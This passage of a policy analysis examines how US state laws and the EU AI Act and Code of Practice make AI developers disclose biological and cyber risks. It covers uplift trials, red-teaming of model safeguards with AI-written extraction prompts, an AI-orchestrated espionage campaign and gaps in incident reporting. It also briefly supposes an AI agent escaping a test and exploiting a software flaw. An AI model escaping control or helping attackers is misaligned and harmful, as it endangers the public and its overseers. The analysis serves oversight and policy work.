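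The card also describes an exercise in which five biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI specialist to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Graders could not reliably distinguish the plant-disease specialists' plans from the generalists'. This suggests the model narrowed the gap in expertise, but every team had it, so the exercise could not measure how much it improved anyone's work.

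The human tests may also have understated the final model's abilities. Participants generally used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without its trained refusals, and Anthropic suspects that this version was somewhat worse at scientific reasoning than the final one. The company discloses this and says the limitation modestly reduces its confidence.

OpenAI's ratings also depend on judgment. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in 2025, it rated the system "High" for biological and chemical risk, which it defines as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI said in *ChatGPT agent* that it lacked "definitive evidence" of this ability and chose the rating as a precaution. It gave the same rating to the GPT-5.6 models it released in August 2026, according to *GPT-5.6 August Update*. A health official should therefore not read "High" as a measure of how much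 a model helps, because a company may assign it when it cannot rule out the danger.

The cards give less information about how well the complete set of safeguards works. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used other AI models to write prompts meant to extract dangerous biological help. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that the company had not used in training, which makes the test more demanding. OpenAI reports high refusal rates, but it tested the model without the separate filters that protect the public service, so the result covers only one layer of protection. Officials would also need to know how often an attack gets past all the layers and how soon the company notices.

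### Trials that compare people with and without AI

A test of the model alone cannot show what a person could do with its help. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) recounts that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was unclear whether o3 would help a beginner do laboratory work.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help people with little laboratory experience do biology tasks. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The final product was a type of virus that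 does not cause disease. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more of the AI group also succeeded.

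These results are reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but less so than the headline figure suggests. So few people finished that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have slightly reduced success, had no effect or substantially increased it. Companies have also replaced the trial's models several times since.

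A computer-based study found a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. The novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets for which the study had expert scores. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems.

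Zhang's result is also relevant to SB 53's exclusion of public information. Both groups could search the internet, but the group with AI was far better at getting correct answers, so public information can still be out of a novice's reach.

The study's results on safeguards are less encouraging, as almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information that could serve harmful as well as legitimate purposes. Participants were reporting their own impressions, and much of that information may have been harmless in context, but the finding is a reason to ask developers for more than a refusal rate on test prompts.

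The findings in the system cards are broadly consistent with these trials. In both, the models do very well on written problems, but people still struggle to put the answers into practice. Anthropic's testers found that users without expertise tended to carry the model's errors into their own work. Participants in the laboratory trial had a similar problem because the models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks.

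But the newest card, for Mythos 5.1, contains little direct evidence of how much the model helps people, because it gives no results comparing people with and without it. Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Mythos Preview lists two trials of how much the model helped people in its table of contents. In one, no participant produced a plan that experts judged both greatly improved by the model and credible to carry out, according to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of the card. Anthropic says it may skip such trials for models that do not advance the frontier. That saves effort, but several modest improvements could add up to a large one before anyone runs another trial.

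### How complete the reports are

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) is a checklist for judging whether a company has described its chemical and biological tests well enough for outsiders to assess them. Its 28 criteria fall into six categories: the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and scoring, how the company drew out the model's abilities, the results, the comparison with human performance, and the conclusions.

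Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in their comparison, but none met the other seven. No report gave an example question, a full account of how the company elicited the model's abilities, or specific conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong.

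Missing details can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress, but the company had used an easier multiple-choice format. When SecureBio, the test's developer, ran the harder version it recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google's report compared Gemini only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

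By the same criteria, the Mythos 5.1 card does well to state in advance which scores would be notable, give several human comparisons and report the chemist's disagreement. However, it includes no sample questions from the virology tests and refers readers to earlier cards for the tests' details. STREAM's first version doesn't cover expert red-teaming or trials with human participants, the kinds of evidence that now matter most to Anthropic's decision.

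SB 53 requires only summaries, so a developer could ignore almost all of the checklist and still comply. The EU's Code comes much closer to requiring the full checklist. A Model Report must contain samples, an account of elicitation and the conditions for failure, which correspond closely to the three omissions that Reed and colleagues single out. The AI Office should therefore receive what the public reports lacked.

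### Who receives the information

None of the main recipients is a health agency. Cal OES manages emergencies, New York's Department of Financial Services regulates banks and insurers, and the AI Office regulates AI. Health officials can read the public reports but have no guaranteed access to the confidential ones.

| Health agency | Right to confidential reports | How it might receive them |
|---|---|---|
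| US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | None | California may send incident reports to the federal government; New York's office may share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other governmental entities |
| California Department of Public Health | None | Cal OES or the Attorney General may send it incident reports as an "appropriate" state agency |
| European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) | None in the Code | The AI Office would have to share them within the AI Act's confidentiality rules |

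It is unclear whether any of these agencies receives such reports in practice. SB 53 does not require Cal OES to disclose which reports it has passed on, and the Code does not require the AI Office to do so either.

California has two more direct routes. Under the 24-hour rule for imminent danger, a developer could alert a health department about a pathogen, though it might choose the police instead. SB 53 also protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to "a federal authority", which appears to include the CDC. It does not mention state or local health departments.

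In Europe, the Code lists public health first among its types of risk but gives no health body a role. Incident reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to the national authorities that enforce the AI Act.

Delay is likely to be a bigger problem than secrecy. Cal OES may receive an incident report 15 days after the incident is discovered, must weigh the risks of sharing the report before forwarding it, and has no deadline for doing so. A health department preparing for a possible outbreak would mainly need to know the suspected agent, the place and how far the person had got. Cal OES could send those facts at once without revealing anything about the model's design.

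### When a user gets help but nobody is harmed

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a developer discovers that a customer has used its closed frontier model to get substantial help towards making a dangerous pathogen. The company closes the account. The customer has not released anything, and nobody is ill.

SB 53 would not require a report, because nobody stole the weights, the developer did not lose control of the model, and no harm resulted. The provision on deception applies when a model deceives its developer, but here, at most, a customer deceived the model. The 24-hour rule would not apply either, since it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. SB 53 would not require the company to call the police even if the customer still had dangerous materials, though a responsible company would do so anyway.

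Regulators would not learn of this case from the other reports either. The quarterly summaries to Cal OES cover risks from internal use, and this case involved a customer. The company would not have to update a transparency report it had published months earlier. Staying silent would break the law only if the company's own framework promised to notify the authorities in such a case.

The result would be the same in New York and Illinois, because their shorter deadlines apply to the same kinds of incident. Under the Illinois Act, an incident that signals a materially greater catastrophic risk is reportable only if the model used deception against its developer. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* lists "any incident signaling a materially increased catastrophic risk" without that condition, which would cover the customer's case.

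In the EU, the event would probably be a near miss, so the company should reassess the risk, update its Model Report and give the AI Office the new version. The event would not be a serious incident, because nobody suffered serious harm. A near miss involving a similar model from another company can also require an update. But the Code sets no deadline for finishing the update beyond a reasonable time, which may be far too slow if the customer is still trying.

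The answers change as the harm grows. The table assumes that the developer knows its model gave expert-level help.

| Outcome | California | New York and Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release and nobody ill | No report | No report | Probably a Model Report update |
| The customer becomes seriously ill | Probably no report | Probably no report | Report within 15 days |
| A release seriously injures 60 people | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days |

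In the last case, the three states' 24-hour rule would also apply if more people were in imminent danger. AB 1, the California bill that would lower the casualty threshold to one, would probably make the second case reportable. It would not change the first case, where a warning could do the most good.

A duty to report attempted misuse would expose many innocent people to investigation if it covered every suspicious conversation, because students, doctors and vaccine researchers ask about pathogens every day. The law could avoid most of this by requiring a report only after the developer's specialists had reviewed the case and concluded that the person was probably seeking to cause harm and had received substantial help. Such reports should go to law enforcement and a health agency within a day, with the technical explanation to follow.

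## What regulators learn about cyberattack risks

A warning about a model's hacking abilities can reduce the danger if it arrives before attackers find the flaws, because software makers can usually fix flaws they know about. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports that in June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) put the timeline for such attacks at months rather than years.

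A security agency would want early notice that a model has become much better at hacking, details of the flaws the model has found, evidence of misuse, and assurance that the developer is protecting the model's weights.

| What the agency needs | State laws | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Early notice of a jump in hacking ability | A summary at release; summaries of internal-use risk every three months by default | A compute notice, often before training; a six-month outlook in reports on earlier models; full results around release |
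| Flaws the model has found | No duty | No duty |
| Evidence of misuse | Only if it counts as a critical safety incident | A report within five days of learning of the model's role in a serious breach |
| Protection of the weights | A public description in the framework; a report of theft only if someone is hurt | Security measures and their limits in the Model Report; a report of theft within five days |

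None of these laws requires a developer to tell anyone about the flaws its model finds in other companies' software, although that is the information defenders can use most directly.

### How developers measure hacking ability

Many cyber tests are puzzles in which a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. In others, it must write an exploit, which is working code that takes advantage of a known flaw. The most realistic tests use cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must take over one machine at a time. Results from a range can still overstate the danger if nobody is defending the network.

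The developer then compares the results with the thresholds in its own framework. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would initially get its most powerful hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The system card is dated two days later. SB 53 would have let OpenAI wait until the model's release to disclose this publicly.

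Two days is very little time for a hospital or a power company to prepare. US officials may have known earlier through voluntary testing, but no US law guaranteed this.

### Attacks directed by a person

SB 53 counts a cyberattack towards catastrophic risk only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so an attack that a person directs does not count, however much damage it does.

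Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about 30 organizations. The model did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. Those decisions look like meaningful human intervention, so if a similar campaign caused $2 billion in damage, the developer could argue that it was not a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

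Damage on that scale is realistic. US officials put the cost of NotPetya, malware that Russian military hackers released in 2017, at about $10 billion.

When a person makes every decision, the definition still covers a model that gives them expert-level help with a biological weapon, but it does not cover one that gives them expert-level help with a cyberattack on a power grid.

The limit based on human oversight mostly removes cases in which the model did contribute to the harm, because the definition already requires the model to "materially contribute." That requirement also addresses much of the concern behind the limit: security professionals use hacking tools legitimately every day, criminals caused enormous damage without AI, and a developer may find it hard to tell how much its model added to a human-directed attack.

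The limit also affects a developer's duty to follow its safety framework, which SB 53 defines as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks. A company that promised to stop criminals from using its model, and then did not try, could argue that the promise was not part of that framework. The Attorney General might still have a case under California's older laws on deceptive business practices.

The exclusion for lawful activity of the federal government also applies to cyberattacks. If a US agency used a frontier model in a lawful hacking operation, the resulting risk would not count, even if nobody supervised the model.

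The EU's Code has neither limit. Cyber offence is another of the four risks that signatories must always assess. It covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks that a model enables, including by making hacking much easier for people with little skill or increasing the damage skilled attackers can do. Signatories must therefore assess help to human attackers as well as attacks by autonomous agents. The 2025 espionage campaign would fit the Code's description of cyber offence well.

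### Protecting the weights

Stolen weights are especially dangerous if the model is good at hacking, because the thief can run the model without the developer's filters. SB 53 requires large developers only to describe how they protect their unreleased weights, and they may redact that description.

The AI Act itself requires adequate cybersecurity for systemic-risk models and the physical infrastructure they run on, whether or not the provider signed the Code. Signatories must also set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders without state backing, and any other attackers the company expects. To meet the goal, a company can take measures that the Code lists, such as:

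- keeping a record of every device and location that holds the weights;
- encrypting the weights and restricting who can read them;
- checking the backgrounds of staff who could get access;
- having outside experts test the defences.

The company may use other measures if they achieve the same objectives.

The Code does not expressly name hostile governments among the attackers that every signatory must plan for. A company might therefore claim that it did not expect an attack from one, but this would be hard to believe if its model could find weaknesses in the encryption that banks and armies use.

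Signatories do not have to meet these security commitments for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exception is sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model, but officials need accurate comparisons of capability to know when it applies.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted access to it because of the model's hacking ability. Through a program called Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organizations access so that they could find and fix flaws in important software.

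| Recipient | What Anthropic supplied | Whether a disclosure law required it |
|---|---|---|
| The public | A system card and an account of the model's hacking abilities | California required a transparency report, for which a card can substitute |
| Selected organizations | Access to the model | No |
| Maintainers of affected software | Flaws that the model had found | No |
| US government | Discussions of the model's offensive and defensive abilities | No |
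| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Access for testing | No |
| EU | Access, which Anthropic agreed to in June after months of requests | The Commission could not compel access until 2 August |

The disclosures most useful to defenders were therefore voluntary. A company could have kept every flaw secret, or told only its paying customers, and still met its duties under SB 53 as long as it published the required report.

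To make claims about flaws it could not yet describe safely, Anthropic also published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from documents about the flaws. A hash reveals nothing useful about the document, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company has not changed the text.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that at launch the company showed the model finding and exploiting vulnerabilities by itself across a very wide range of software. Outsiders had reason to ask whether the company's public claims were partly marketing, since a model that is too dangerous to release also sounds impressive to customers.

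UK AISI's tests in April supported part of the claim. The model was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But the network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws. In April, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI could not establish how much better the model was in practice at finding flaws.

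Attackers need to find a flaw and exploit it, while defenders mostly need to find it. Epoch AI's firmer conclusion is about exploiting flaws, the ability more useful to attackers. The benefit that Project Glasswing promised defenders depends more on finding flaws, and the public evidence on that ability was unclear. A regulator with the test samples and human comparisons in a Model Report could judge this better than an outside reviewer.

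The EU may need more than an agreement with the developer to secure access to a model. Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reports that the restrictions the US placed on two newer Anthropic models in June also affected users in Europe. The European Commission warned that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners. Since August, the Commission has had the legal power to demand access to a model on the EU market, but if a US order conflicted with that demand, the company would have to break one government's rules.

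### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Much of this cryptography relies on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so no single software company can fix them, and organizations have to move to newer standards based on different problems.

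In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), the companies say they "promptly" told the US government about their discoveries and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Without those dates, outsiders cannot check how prompt the companies were. The statement also contains no hashes of the kind Anthropic used for Mythos Preview, which would let outsiders verify later what the companies had found by the date of the statement.

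The information reached other governments and the public in stages:

- **30 November.** Anthropic published a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards. This was a separate discovery, and independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical.
- **2 December.** The US National Security Agency (NSA) urged faster upgrades, citing private disclosures by AI companies.
- **3 December.** Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the discovery behind the NSA's warning was new and valid and affected algorithms in use.
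- **5 December.** The two companies confirmed that they had made the discoveries.

*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. When asked who had made the discovery, the NCSC's chief technology officer referred questions to the NSA.

There is no public evidence that either company told the EU, and their joint statement mentions only the US government. Gaveas (2026), in *Κομισιόν*, reported that on 3 December the Commission said it shared the NSA's concerns and called for quick adoption of its proposed Quantum Act. The Commission may have been responding to the NSA's public warning, or the companies or a friendly government may have briefed it privately. In the summer, by contrast, OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act of the Hugging Face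 attack, according to Euractiv.

### Whether any disclosure law applied

California's SB 53 does not appear to have required the companies to report the weaknesses. The models were unreleased, so no transparency report was due. Nobody was hurt, and finding a weakness is not a critical safety incident. A company's summaries of internal-use risk might have mentioned the models' new abilities, but those summaries go to Cal OES, not to the federal government. Because human researchers were directing the tests, a company could also argue that the work did not involve the kind of cyberattack the law covers. The duties in New York and Illinois had not yet taken effect.

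A European duty is more plausible, though still uncertain. An unreleased model does not need a Model Report, and a weakness that nobody has exploited is not a serious incident. But the companies said they were strengthening safeguards on both their commercial and internal models to keep the models from helping develop attacks on widely used cryptography. If the discoveries showed that models already on sale could give such help, the companies' earlier reasons for calling the risk acceptable might no longer hold. Both companies signed the Code, so they would then have to update their Model Reports. The updates would have to describe the change in risk, but not necessarily the mathematical weakness.

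These laws therefore did not require the American disclosures. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, linked them to the commitments the companies had made at the White House in September. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "critical" that the companies act responsibly, as they had promised, but those commitments are not legally binding.

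### Who should hear first

There is a strong case for withholding the methods, because publishing the attack now would help criminals and hostile governments long before most organizations could protect themselves. Companies can often distribute a software fix within days, but replacing cryptography across banks, governments and old equipment takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish moving their own systems to new cryptography until the first half of 2027, although they will move critical systems sooner.

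Anthropic has published cryptographic research when the danger was smaller. In July 2026, it described how Mythos Preview had helped weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and attack a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use. This is a reasonable basis for deciding what to publish, but the company makes that decision alone.

Partial disclosure also has drawbacks. Caputo and colleagues report that messages that seemed to conflict made it hard even for cybersecurity experts to judge the threat, while the prices of Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged. The government and the companies coordinated their statements on 5 December partly to avoid repeating this confusion. They could have avoided some of the confusion by explaining from the start that the NSA's warning and Anthropic's paper of 30 November concerned different discoveries.

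Telling only one government first also requires trust in that government. The NSA protects American networks but also breaks into foreign ones, and the United States has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret and use it. The NSA's public call for upgrades suggests that it put defence first in this case. Other countries still depended on what the US government chose to share, even though their citizens use the same internet. Developers could reduce that dependence by confidentially telling several trusted national agencies at once which algorithms are affected and how much an attack is estimated to cost.

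### Existing systems for reporting flaws

Security researchers normally report a flaw privately to the software's maintainers, allow time for a fix (often 90 days), and then publish it. The flaw usually receives a public identification number, which helps organizations check whether they are exposed. AI developers can use this system too, but the frontier AI laws do not require them to. An AI regulator that received thousands of detailed flaw reports would mostly have to forward them to maintainers, so it makes more sense for developers to contact the maintainers directly.

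Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report a flaw in their product once they learn that an attacker is exploiting it. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of making a fix available. The reports go to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

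Suppose an AI model finds a serious flaw in a hospital's scheduling software on 1 March 2027, and the model's developer tells the software's manufacturer that day. If nobody has exploited the flaw, the manufacturer does not have to report it. If the manufacturer learns at noon on 10 March that criminals are using the flaw, it must send an early warning by noon on 11 March. The AI developer has no reporting duty under the Act in either case, because the flaw is not in its own product.

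An AI developer would have the duty for its own covered products, such as a coding tool that customers install on their computers. The Act generally does not cover services that people reach only through a website, so it excludes much of what developers of closed models sell.

The Act's wording may not cover attacks by AI agents. It refers to exploitation by a "malicious actor", and an agent that escapes during a test and exploits a flaw is not obviously malicious. The manufacturer might therefore doubt whether it had to report the flaw. Reporting it would still be wiser, since the Act also allows voluntary reports and a criminal could exploit the same flaw the next day.

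The Act does little about December's cryptographic weaknesses, because nobody has reported an attack that uses them and they affect many manufacturers' products at once. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) is more useful here. It warns that cryptography is changing faster than people are used to and urges organizations to keep pace. A company that can replace one algorithm without rebuilding its whole system will need less notice the next time a model finds a weakness.

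### More reports than fixes

The number of known flaws is rising faster than many organizations can respond. By mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been added to public records that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and if that share stays constant while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws will also double.

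Large companies can fix security flaws quickly when they devote enough people and tools to the work. Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October, more than in any earlier full year. Many important open-source programs, however, depend on a few volunteers.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. By that count, about 4% were marked as fixed. The true share may be higher, because maintainers may have fixed some flaws that weren't yet marked as fixed. Others may have been too recent or too minor to deal with. Even so, maintainers still had most of the work to do.

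A backlog of unfixed flaws can grow quickly. If a small team can fix 20 flaws a month but receives 100 reports, it will have 480 unfixed flaws after six months. Clearing them would take another two years even if no more reports arrived. Meanwhile, attackers with a similar model could find the same flaws without seeing the reports.

A law that only required developers to report every flaw could make this worse. A more useful law would require developers that report many flaws to remove duplicates, identify the most dangerous flaws and include a tested fix where they can. Maintainers would still have to check each fix, because a faulty one can break the software or introduce another flaw.
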